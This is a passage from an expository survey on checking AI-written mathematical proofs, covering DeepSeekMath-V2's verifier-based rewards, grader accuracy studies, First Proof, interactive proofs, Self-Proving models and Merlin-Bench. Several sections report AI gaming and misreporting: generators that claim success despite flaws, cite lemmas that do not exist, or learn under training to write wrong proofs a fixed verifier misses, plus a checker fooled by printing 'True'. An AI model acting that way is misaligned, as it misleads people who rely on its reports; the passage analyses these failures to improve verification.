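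Other researchers also have to decide when a criticism counts as correct. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test in which a verifier gets credit for finding a known error if it points to the error's location or anywhere within the passage that contains it. If the location is recorded only as the whole proof, a verifier could get credit for wrongly objecting to a correct line.

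### Rewarding the proof writer

The second half of the training produces a *generator*, which writes proofs and earns a reward from the verifier. Shao and colleagues noticed that when they asked a generator to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to claim success even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z)

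R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z multiplies the accuracy of the generator's own score, again calculated as 1 − |s′ − s|, by the meta-verification score for its written self-assessment. The table assumes a correctly formatted response and a full meta-verification score.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
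| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that can't solve a problem gets a higher reward for reporting the failure than for claiming success, and a correct solution gets a much higher reward than either. However, the formula rewards agreement with the verifier's score s, which matches honest self-grading only when the verifier is right. If the generator writes a flawed proof and the verifier misses the flaw, the generator gets 0.76 for reporting the flaw and grading itself 0, but 1 for grading itself 1.

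### Labels without experts

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the verifier needs new training examples. Expert grading is slow, and Shao and colleagues replaced it with the following procedure:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof n times.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier judges m times whether the fault is real, and the majority decides.
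3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score survive, the proof receives that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that survives, the proof receives the label 1. The team discards any remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

Repeating the analysis helps because a verifier may detect a fault in one analysis and miss it in another. If it detects a given fault 30% of the time, eight analyses will all miss it about 6% of the time, and 64 will almost never all miss it. Checking a reported fault is also easier than finding one.

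In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't give a rate of agreement. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, proofs with that error receive the label 1, which trains the next verifier to accept them.

### Contest results and what has overtaken them

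For the hardest problems, the final model began with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It kept the 64 proofs with the best average scores, paired each with eight of its analyses and wrote a revised proof for every pair. The search stopped after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Experts then graded the best proof for each problem.

| Contest | Problems solved completely | Share of points |
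|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human contestant scored 90. It also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems that DeepSeek compiled, but its own verifier did the grading, so the contest results are much better evidence.

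By late 2026, contest problems were no longer a demanding test. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, reported in October that GPT-6 Astra had solved seven out of ten for a total of $36. DeepSeek's grading rules would also need to change for research, because a proof that cites a published theorem without proving it can't score 1, and nearly every research paper does this.

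### How well graders agree with experts

A grader can mistakenly accept a wrong proof (a *false acceptance*) or reject a correct one (a *false rejection*). Overall accuracy does not distinguish between these mistakes. If only 20% of the proofs are correct, a program that rejects everything is 80% accurate.

Models without special training as graders seem to be too generous. *QEDBench* (2026) compares model and expert grades for university-level proofs, and finds that models such as Claude Opus 4.5 gave average scores up to 0.18 higher than the experts did. This suggests that false acceptances are a larger problem than false rejections, but the difference in averages doesn't give the rate of either, because harsh grades on some proofs cancel generous grades on others.

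*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tests 20 leading models on proofs from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) with planted errors. Experts graded all the proofs, and the models fell short of expert-level agreement. The best method in the study improved on an earlier grader by 26.4% on a measure of agreement that counts large differences more heavily. That figure also combines the two kinds of mistake. The LeanReviewBench results separate them, but they cover formal statements rather than proofs.

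Experts are a fairly stable standard for grading proofs of contest problems. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of model-written proofs, human judges could decline to grade a proof they found too convoluted, and they marked fewer than 3% as uncertain. Research proofs are harder to grade. *RMA* (2026) describes a study that gave each problem to at least three experts and recorded a proof as correct only if all agreed, and as inconclusive if they split.

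### TCS-Bench: grading with the answer in hand

*TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) made the grader's job easier by showing it a correct proof. The benchmark has 300 tasks from papers at the leading conferences in theoretical computer science. A model receives the definitions and earlier results it needs and must prove a stated theorem or lemma. The benchmark can make a task harder by removing some of the earlier results, which the model must then prove as well.

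The grader receives the same material plus the published proof. It runs Gemini 3.1 Flash, an inexpensive Google model, four times on each proof and accepts the proof if at least three runs rate it correct. Its prompt allows routine omissions but not critical gaps. The grader's verdicts matched expert labels on more than 90% of 100 proofs, half of them correct and half incorrect. Paparas and colleagues call these proofs held out, but they also describe tuning the prompt on the same task, so accuracy on new proofs may be lower.

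Accuracy above 90% means at most nine mistakes in 100. If all nine were false acceptances, the grader would accept 18% of wrong proofs, and if all nine were false rejections, it would reject 18% of correct ones. In the published scores, the grader accepted 30.3% of the proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the same error rates applied, the share of those proofs that were correct could be anywhere from 15% to 37%.

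At the top of the table, GPT-5.6 Pro scored 68% and Colosseum, a Google system that combines two Gemini models, scored 71%. A Gemini model did the grading, so the difference of about nine tasks could come from a few errors that Gemini models tend to overlook.

A reference proof gives the grader a correct argument to compare with, shows which steps are difficult and confirms that the statement is true. It can also mislead the grader, because a valid proof may take a different approach. The grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) therefore presents the reference and the marking scheme as guidance, and doesn't require a proof to use the same lemmas or technique.

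An open problem has no reference, and nobody knows whether the statement is true. Paparas and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, BrokenMath, in which leading models tried to prove false statements between 29% and 70% of the time. A grader can reject such a proof at once if it has an answer key, but otherwise it has to find the error. A grader's accuracy on TCS-Bench is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a claimed proof of an open conjecture.

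### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, of which 200 are correct. A verifier accepts 95% of the correct proofs and 10% of the wrong ones, so it accepts 190 correct proofs and 80 wrong ones. Only about 70% of the accepted proofs are correct, even though the verifier classifies 91% of all the proofs correctly.

A starting share of 20% correct proofs is realistic for hard problems. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes data in which 24% to 27% of the USAMO proofs from three models were correct, according to labels assigned with the help of language models. On Putnam problems, 66% of the proofs from one of those models were correct. At that rate, about 95% of the proofs the same verifier accepted would be correct.

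Asking the verifier several times can help a lot, provided its mistakes are independent. The table uses the same 1,000 proofs.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 190 | 80 | 70% |
| Three of four independent verdicts | 197 | 3 | 98.5% |
| Four of four independent verdicts | 163 | 0.08 | 99.95% |
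| Four of four, but the verdicts are always identical | 190 | 80 | 70% |
| Four of four, but 40 wrong proofs always pass | 163 | 40 | 80% |

The three-of-four rule of TCS-Bench is a good compromise here, since it also accepts more correct proofs than a single verdict. Requiring unanimity raises the share above 99.9% but rejects 37 of the 200 correct proofs.

The last row assumes that half of the verifier's false acceptances come from a blind spot, a kind of error it never detects, and that its other mistakes are random. Running the verifier more times then makes the results worse. If the rule required 64 acceptances out of 64, only seven or eight correct proofs would pass, but so would all 40 wrong proofs in the blind spot, and 84% of the accepted proofs would be wrong. DeepSeek's search does require 64 out of 64. It loses fewer correct proofs because its verifier apparently raises few false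 objections and because the model can revise a proof after each one, but neither of these removes a blind spot.

Some evidence suggests that models overlook their own mistakes. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 judged 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs correctly but only 81% of its own. Gemini was almost as accurate on o3's proofs (89%) as on its own (91%), so the difficulty of o3's proofs doesn't seem to explain the gap. o3 seemed to have particular trouble judging its own work, and Gemini did not. The study also proposes a better measure of this bias: the rate at which a model accepts its own wrong proofs minus the rate at which it accepts other models'.

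Using verifiers from different companies should therefore make their mistakes more independent, though someone has to check that each one returned a verdict. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a committee of Gemini, GPT and Claude models that reviewed a false proof. Gemini and GPT found real flaws, but the call to Claude returned an error, which the software recorded as a rejection, so the verdict looked unanimous. Counting a failed call as a rejection is the safer choice because it can't let a wrong proof through, but it can block a correct one. Anyone who used these records to measure agreement between the models would also overestimate it.

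### Training against a fixed verifier

All of these calculations assume that the generator stays the same. Training changes it, and a fixed verifier rewards any change that gets more proofs accepted. The generator could learn to prove more theorems, but it could also learn to write wrong proofs whose errors the verifier is more likely to miss.

In the example above, the verifier accepts 270 of the 1,000 proofs. Suppose training doesn't help the generator solve more problems, but its wrong proofs now pass 60% of the time instead of 10%. The verifier then accepts 670 proofs, so the reward more than doubles, but only 28% of the accepted proofs are correct. The verifier hasn't changed, so its accuracy on the original test set would be the same as before.

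Searching through many attempts has a similar effect without any training. If a model writes 64 wrong proofs of something it can't prove, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 99.9%. Requiring four independent acceptances for each proof lowers it to 0.6%.

A learned verifier's soundness error could be close to 1, because it probably accepts some wrong proof reliably. Training a model against the verifier is a way of searching for such a proof.

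To address this, Shao and colleagues keep retraining the verifier on the generator's latest proofs. Expert grades show that the final model's best proofs were mostly correct, so the generator had not simply learned to fool the verifier. Shao and colleagues also report that when the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its attempt. But they don't report a comparison with a verifier that stayed fixed, so we can't tell how much the retraining helped. The generator and verifier also share weights, since each round of generator training starts from the verifier, and this could make them miss the same errors.

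Another remedy is to train the grader on wrong proofs designed to fool it. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* introduces TROJAN, a method for producing many such proofs, and reports that training on them brought a model's grades closer to those of experts. This doesn't show that the improved grader would resist being fooled by a generator that keeps training against it.

Developers can also replace the learned verifier with an algorithm whose soundness error is known, or have two models argue before a judge. The next two sections describe these options in turn.

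### First Proof: when experts do the grading

First Proof shows how much work it takes to grade research proofs properly. In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (2026) and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could try the questions, and nobody formally graded the attempts. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, OpenAI first said that at least five of its proofs were probably correct, then raised the number to six. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six. The same article reports that publicly available models had confidently offered proofs for all ten problems, and two of those proofs held up. According to Harvard FAS, the organisers found some solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness".

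For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran the tests themselves and recruited about 30 experts. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) covers 39 proofs from four systems. Each proof had two or three referees, who didn't know which system had written it. They could call the proof essentially flawless, ask for minor revisions, ask for major revisions, or reject it. A verdict of essentially flawless or minor revisions counted as a pass.

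The organisers gave referees a test for errors that seemed fixable. The revision was minor if the referee was so sure a competent mathematician could fix the error that nobody would need to check the correction, and major otherwise. DeepSeek's score of 0.5 also covers minor errors, but DeepSeek has no equally clear rule for which errors count as minor.

For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that passed. The referees repeatedly saw proofs that treated routine steps in great detail and hurried through the hardest step, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. In one proof, the system relied on a lemma that it attributed to the literature. The referees couldn't find the lemma there and constructed a counterexample to it. A model that grades mainly on how thorough a proof looks could easily miss faults like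 these, and a model that can't open the cited papers has no direct way to check the citations.

The third batch, in October, tested five systems on ten new problems. Thirty experts scored correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. The results are from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), and the system descriptions are from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

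| System | Underlying model | Correct proofs |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil's lead over GPT-6 Astra could come from combining models from different companies, but it could also come from the extra computing, since its run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36.

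*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* also describes a system called Ansatz, which its developers tested on the same problems. A language model graded the results only by comparing them with the published answers and didn't review the proofs, as the paper acknowledges. Such a check can be very weak. For example, one problem in the second batch asked whether a certain geometric object is always contractible, meaning it can shrink continuously to a point. The answer is no, and a system that guessed would be right half the time.

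In the third batch, a wrong proof could lose points and a missing one scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, points out that this scoring accounts for the burden of reading an incorrect proof. It also rewards systems that can detect their own failures. If a correct proof earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof would raise the expected score only when the proof was more likely right than wrong. The generator in the example above would lose an average of 0.6 points per proof if it submitted everything, but would gain an average of 0.4 per submission if it submitted only the proofs its verifier accepted.

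Only Siege seems to have declined any problems. It declined five, and three of the five proofs it submitted were correct. All the proofs Humanize submitted contained major errors.

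## Self-Proving models and Merlin-Bench: language models as provers in interactive proofs

Developers can measure how often a learned verifier is right, but they can't bound its soundness error, the probability that it accepts a false claim. In an *interactive proof*, the verifier asks the prover random questions, and a false claim passes with at most a small, known probability, however clever the prover is. Researchers have begun to use language models as provers, with mixed success.

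### Questions in place of a written proof

With a certificate, the verifier reads what the prover wrote and can't ask questions. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares this to reading a proof in a book. According to *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024), Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced proofs in which the verifier asks questions.

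An interactive proof puts no limit on the prover's computing power. The verifier can toss coins but must finish in polynomial time, so its running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the claim's length. The usual definition allows the verifier to accept a false claim, or to reject an honest prover, with probability up to one third. Repeating the exchange can make both error probabilities arbitrarily small.

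### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can certify that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the renaming. Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every pair of graphs that are not isomorphic.

Suppose one graph joins six points in a hexagon and the other joins them in two separate triangles. Both have six lines, with two at every point. The prover claims that they are not isomorphic, and the verifier tests the claim as follows:

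1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs.
2. It renames the points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.

An honest prover only has to look at whether the graph is in one piece, so it always answers correctly.

Suppose that both graphs are hexagons with different labels, and the prover falsely claims that they are not isomorphic. There are 60 ways to join six labelled points in a hexagon. The random renaming makes all 60 equally likely, whichever graph the verifier chose, so the renamed graph contains no information about the coin. The prover can only guess, with a half chance of being right each time. The chance that it guesses correctly in all 23 rounds is 2^-23, or about one in 8.4 million. The verifier can also send all 23 graphs at once, because together they still contain no information about the coins.

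The verifier's work is easy because it only renames points and compares answers. Telling large graphs apart can be very hard, but the verifier doesn't need the prover's method for doing it.

The coin tosses must stay secret until the prover has answered. A record of the exchange proves nothing to anyone else, because the two parties could have agreed on the coin tosses beforehand. A record of a passed Miller–Rabin test has the same weakness.

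### Checking a sum without adding it up

The *sum-check protocol* lets a verifier check the total of a very long sum. A short example is the sum of g(x, y) = x + xy over all four choices of 0 or 1 for x and y, computed modulo 101 (keeping only the remainder after division by 101). The values are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the total is 3.

1. The prover claims that the total is 3.
2. The prover adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the result, 3x. The verifier checks that the values of 3x at 0 and 1 add up to 3.
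3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x, say 5. Since 3x is 15 there, the prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 15.
4. The prover sends g(5, y) = 5 + 5y. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 10, add up to 15.
5. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7. The polynomial 5 + 5y is 40 there. The verifier calculates g(5, 7) = 5 + 35 = 40 and accepts.

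Suppose the prover claims instead that the total is 4. It can't send 3x, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 3, but it could send 4x, whose values add up to 4. Two different polynomials of the form a + bx agree at no more than one of the 101 points, and 4x and 3x agree only at 0. If the verifier picks 5, the prover has to justify the value 20 when the true value is 15. It could then send 5 + 10y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 20. At y = 7 this gives 75, but g(5, 7) is 40, so the verifier rejects.

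The verifier accepts a false total only if a random number is a point where the prover's false polynomial agrees with the true one. The chance of this is at most 1/101 in each of the two rounds, so at most 2/101, or about 2%, overall.

The bound requires the verifier to pick each number after receiving the polynomial. A prover who knew that x would be 5 could claim a total of 4 and send 23 + 59x. The values at 0 and 1 are 23 and 82, which add up to 105, or 4 modulo 101. At 5 the value is 318, or 15 modulo 101, which is the true value. The prover could then answer honestly and pass every remaining check.

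For this sum, the verifier could more easily have added the four terms. With 300 variables there would be 2^300 terms, far too many to add, but the protocol would take only 300 rounds, each with one short polynomial, and the verifier would still calculate g at only one point, at the end. Using the larger prime 2^61 − 1 instead of 101 would reduce the error bound for the example to about one in 10^18. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* proves the security of a general version in the proof assistant Isabelle, so readers don't have to rely on a pencil-and-paper argument for the bound.

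### Which claims have interactive proofs

The sum-check protocol can prove that a logical formula has no solution. Each clause becomes a polynomial that is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. The product of these polynomials is 1 for a solution and 0 for any other assignment, so the sum over all assignments counts the solutions. The prover must show that this sum is zero.

In the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, the formula for the numbers up to 7,825 has 18,944 clauses with three literals each. The prover's messages would contain at most one number for each literal and one for each variable, or about 65,000 numbers. The modulus would have to be larger than 2^7825 so that a nonzero number of solutions could not be a multiple of it, and each number would therefore take about a kilobyte. The whole proof would fit in about 63 megabytes, compared with 200 terabytes for the DRAT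 refutation. However, nobody knows a practical way to calculate these messages, and the obvious method adds up 2^7825 terms.

Adi Shamir proved that the problems that have interactive proofs with a polynomial number of rounds (the class IP) are exactly those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes (the class PSPACE). One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A powerful enough prover could also convince a verifier that a statement has no formal proof shorter than a million characters, although no short certificate is known for claims of that kind.

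Designers of interactive proofs can require that an honest prover always succeeds, a property called perfect completeness. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) notes that interactive proofs with this property are as powerful as interactive proofs in general. Programmers have also begun to use interactive proofs in software tools. *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker, a program that checks whether a system can misbehave, that certifies its results interactively.

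### The PCP theorem and its catch

A verifier who reads a few random lines of a long proof will usually miss a single false one. The *PCP theorem*, named after "probabilistically checkable proofs", shows that the prover can rewrite any formal proof, making it at most polynomially longer, so that the verifier needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, and if the claim is false, whatever the prover writes fails at least half the time. Twenty independent checks reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to about one in a million.

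The rewriting relies on the same fact about polynomials as the sum-check protocol. Suppose a text consists of 1,000 numbers. The prover uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial modulo the prime 1,000,003 and writes down its value at every point. Two different polynomials with 1,000 coefficients agree at 999 points at most, so changing a single number in the text changes more than 99.9% of the values. The verifier must also check that the values come from such a polynomial and that the encoded text follows the rules of proof. The hard part of the theorem is doing this while reading only a few bits.

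The encoding requires a complete formal proof. An ordinary mathematical article leaves out routine steps and relies on the reader to supply them, so it has no fixed rules for the encoding to test. Someone must first formalise the argument, which is usually most of the work. The Lean kernel can then check every line, so the encoding adds only a faster check for the recipient.

A faster check could be worthwhile for a proof as large as the Pythagorean one. A later section covers a related method that lets the prover keep the proof secret. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes how a prover could make experts "statistically certain" that it has a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but this prover, too, must already have the proof.

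### Models that prove their own answers

A language model that scores 90% on an algebra test may still be wrong about the question a student has just asked. The student would like evidence about that particular answer. To provide it, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose *Self-Proving models*, which give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verification algorithm. (Goldwasser is one of the inventors of interactive proofs.)

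The definition requires a verifier V for the task and a source of random inputs, written μ. For an input x, the model P gives an answer y and then answers V's questions. The model's *verifiability* is

ver(P) = Pr[V accepts y], for x drawn from μ and y from P(x).

A model is β-Self-Proving if its verifiability is at least β. If the verifier V has soundness error s, such a model answers correctly with probability at least β − s.

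| Property | What has it | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The verifier | For every input, if the prover is honest |
| Soundness | The verifier | For every input, every wrong answer and every prover |
| Verifiability | The model | On average over inputs from one source |

The last property is much weaker than the other two. A model that can prove 96% of its answers about numbers up to 10,000 might prove none of its answers about larger ones. The verifier would still reject wrong answers about larger numbers, even from a different model trained to deceive it. Developers therefore have to measure a Self-Proving model's average success rate, but they can prove in advance that the verifier will reject wrong answers.

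Amit and colleagues give two ways to train such a model. In the first, *Transcript Learning*, the model learns to imitate exchanges that the verifier accepted. Someone must first produce these exchanges, which is easy if an efficient program can act as the honest prover. For some tasks, developers can choose a solution first and then construct a problem that it solves. These problems may have patterns that real ones lack, and the model could learn those patterns without learning to solve the problems.

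*Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* (RLVF) doesn't need examples. The model tries to prove its own answers and earns a reward whenever the verifier accepts. A model that never succeeds learns nothing this way, so Amit and colleagues suggest starting with Transcript Learning.

Because the verifier is sound, RLVF avoids a problem with training against a learned grader, which can reward arguments that merely look convincing. When the soundness error is zero, a model can raise its reward only by proving more correct answers. When the error is small but not zero, the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim grows with the number of attempts. A prover that tried a false claim a million times against an error of 2^-23 would have about an 11% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers who plan many millions of attempts should add more rounds, which add little overhead.

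Amit and colleagues also prove that Transcript Learning produces a Self-Proving model under certain conditions, and that proofs with shorter messages need fewer training examples. However, one condition is a form of convexity that neural networks generally don't satisfy, so the theorem is only a rough guide to practice.

### Proving a greatest common divisor

The team tested both methods on the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers. The GCD of 212 and 159 is 53. The proof consists of two whole numbers, here 1 and −1, and the verifier checks two things:

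- 53 divides both 212 and 159.
- 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide the left-hand side of the equation, and therefore 53, so no common divisor is larger than 53. The soundness error is zero because the two checks together reject every wrong answer. For example, a model that claimed the GCD was 1 could pass the divisibility check, but every integer combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so no pair of integers would give 1.

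The model was a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with 6.3 million parameters. The researchers trained it from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. In one version of Transcript Learning, the training data also included steps of the Euclidean algorithm, the standard way to find a GCD. The model could write these steps before its proof, but the verifier received only the proof.

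| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not tested |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Writing a proof was much harder for the model than finding the answer. After plain Transcript Learning, it gave a correct answer with an invalid proof for about 38% of the pairs. The verifier rejected 39.7% of its answers, but only about 3% of the rejected answers were wrong. A rejection was therefore weak evidence that an answer was wrong, although an acceptance proved it correct.

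Intermediate steps helped most, and those training runs took about 75 minutes each, compared with more than a month for the RLVF run. The size of the RLVF improvement is uncertain because elsewhere the paper gives a final figure of 79.3% and starting figures of 40% and 48%. The models also proved answers for more pairs than they could have by copying the algorithm for the number of steps shown in training, so they seem to have learned something more general.

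The GCD demonstration uses an easy problem, since a short program can find both the GCD and its proof. The verifier sends no queries, so the interaction consists of a single certificate. Each new task also requires a separately trained model.

The larger restriction is that someone has to write a sound verifier for each task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) instead studies trained verifiers, which could cover more tasks but lose the guarantee for every input. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who questions a language model and may make mistakes. It notes that the guarantees in earlier work by the same authors assumed an idealised verifier and independent rounds. Both assumptions are doubtful for people. Someone who misunderstands the first answer may misunderstand the next 22 for the same reason, and the probability of error would then be far above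 2^-23.

### Merlin-Bench: a hundred claims to prove

The benchmark Merlin-Bench tests general-purpose language models as provers. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, named it after the traditional name for the prover. The verifier is Arthur, here an ordinary program. The benchmark has 100 cases from 15 families of problems, in three tiers:

- *Tier 1* has 36 cases that need a single certificate, such as a solution to a logical formula or a largest possible flow through a network.
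- *Tier 2* has 40 cases that need a genuine exchange, from six families that include graph non-isomorphism and sum-check.
- *Tier 3* has 24 cases that use existing tools: eight each for Lean, DRAT and Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification.

The models work as agents that can write and run their own programs. They have ten minutes for each case and only one attempt.

The easiest graph case uses two graphs with the same number of points and three lines at each point. The points of one graph can be coloured with two colours so that every line joins different colours, but the other graph contains a loop of odd length, which makes this impossible. An agent that notices this difference can write a short program to identify all 24 of Arthur's graphs. The hardest case uses graphs with 10,800 points that differ only in a parity that depends on the whole graph.

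Every sum-check case has at least 2^288 terms, so the agent must find a shortcut. In one case with 384 variables, the polynomial is a product with a separate factor for each variable, so the prover needs only 384 small sums. The small example above also factors this way, since x + xy = x(1 + y), and its total is (0 + 1) × (1 + 2) = 3. The chance that Arthur accepts a false total is below 2^-50.

Another family asks the agent to show that a circuit has many possible outputs, without listing them. Arthur publishes 128 random conditions, and for each one the agent tries to find an input whose output satisfies it. On average, the agent can meet at least four-fifths of the conditions if the circuit has many outputs, but at most a quarter if it has only a sixteenth as many. Arthur accepts if the agent meets at least 64, and the chance of accepting a circuit with that few outputs is about one in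 nine million.

### The scores

Shu and colleagues tested ten models. The table shows the cases each model passed in one run.

| Model | Tier 1 (36) | Tier 2 (40) | Tier 3 (24) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
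| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 | 10 | 9 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 |
| GLM 5.3 | 17 | 9 | 6 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 18 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

Over three separate runs, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62.0 cases on average: 25.0 in Tier 1, 21.0 in Tier 2 and 16.0 in Tier 3. Terra averaged 41.3, including 9.3 in Tier 2. Sol's Tier 2 average is three cases below its score in the table, so small differences in the table, such as Sol's three-case lead over Claude 5 Opus, may be due to chance.

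The scores also depend on the software around the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 36 cases with DeepSeek's own agent software and 32 with OpenAI's Codex. The ability to run programs mattered far more. On 18 cases from Tier 1, removing it cut Sol's passes from 12 to two and Terra's from ten to two.

The absolute scores are hard to interpret because of how Shu and colleagues chose the cases. They kept a case only if Sol could complete it in time after seeing the hidden structure and a reference solution, and if at least one weaker model failed without that help. This removed the easiest and hardest cases for these models, and using Sol to select cases may have given it an advantage. The tests didn't include GPT-6 Astra.

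### Why the agents failed

Shu and colleagues examined one Tier 2 run each from Sol and Terra. They checked whether the agent had found a suitable method and, separately, whether it had made a practical error, such as sending a badly formatted message or losing track of the exchange.

| Outcome in Tier 2 | Sol | Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 24 | 9 |
| Failed with a broadly correct method | 8 | 7 |
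| Failed without a suitable method | 8 | 24 |
| Cases with a practical error | 7 | 18 |

Half of Sol's failures came after it had found a broadly correct method, whereas most of Terra's came from not finding one. Sol's failed attempts lasted 532 seconds on average, close to the ten-minute limit, so extra time might have helped with some of them.

Terra passed nine Tier 2 cases without advice and 14 with practical tips, such as saving Arthur's messages and leaving time for the final submission. General mathematical hints helped it find a suitable method in six more cases, but it still passed only nine. When the advice explained how each case was built and suggested a strategy, Terra passed 22. It could carry out many of the proofs but often failed to see what made a case solvable. People who use a model as a prover may help it most by telling it what they know about the structure of the problem.

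Experience with abstract interactive proofs may also help with practical tools. Shu and colleagues had Sol write a study guide based on its attempts at the first two tiers, then tested the guide on an enlarged set of 48 Tier 3 cases. Sol passed 65% with a guide written without access to those attempts and 73% with the guide based on them. Terra passed 36% with a guide written without access to Sol's attempts and 51% with the guide based on them. On the 16 DRAT cases, Terra's average rose from 4.3 to 8.7, while Sol's rose only from 12.0 to 12.7. Terra's improvement is fairly convincing, but Sol's is about as large as the variation between runs. On a separate set of Dafny tasks, Sol did slightly worse with its own guide.

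### Weak provers and a sound verifier

Every claim in the scored cases is true, so when an agent fails, Arthur has declined to accept a true claim because the agent didn't prove it. The scores therefore measure how good the provers are. They give no evidence about the soundness error, the chance that Arthur accepts a false claim, because the agents never had a false claim to defend.

The guarantee comes from mathematical proofs like the one for 2/101. In Tier 2, these proofs show that the soundness error is below 2^-23 for every family, even for a prover much stronger than any current model. An honest prover always succeeds in five of the six families, and in the circuit family its chance of being rejected is below 10^-10, so failures are almost never due to bad luck with Arthur's questions.

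However, these proofs cover only the protocols, so a bug in Arthur's code could still let a false claim through. An AI agent wrote the code and tested that it rejected invalid proofs. The human reviewers focused on those tests and on whether the cases made sense, and looked less closely at the details of the code. Such tests can miss an unusual attack, as with the ComBench program that would apparently have accepted a submission that printed "True" itself.

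Shu and colleagues also propose a test that would include false claims, though they haven't used it for any published score. The agent would try to prove a claim and its negation in separate sessions, and would get credit only if exactly one attempt succeeded. Nobody would need to know the answer in advance, so the test could use open problems.

Their example is the Conway 99-graph, a hypothetical graph with 99 points in which any two joined points have exactly one common neighbour and any two unjoined points have exactly two. Nobody knows whether it exists. If it does, the agent could submit it, and a program could quickly check all 4,851 pairs of points. If it doesn't, IP = PSPACE guarantees that a powerful enough prover could convince Arthur of that too. The person running Arthur would have excellent evidence that no such graph exists, but other mathematicians would have to question the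 prover themselves or trust that Arthur's questions had been random.

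## Debate: checking only the disputed step

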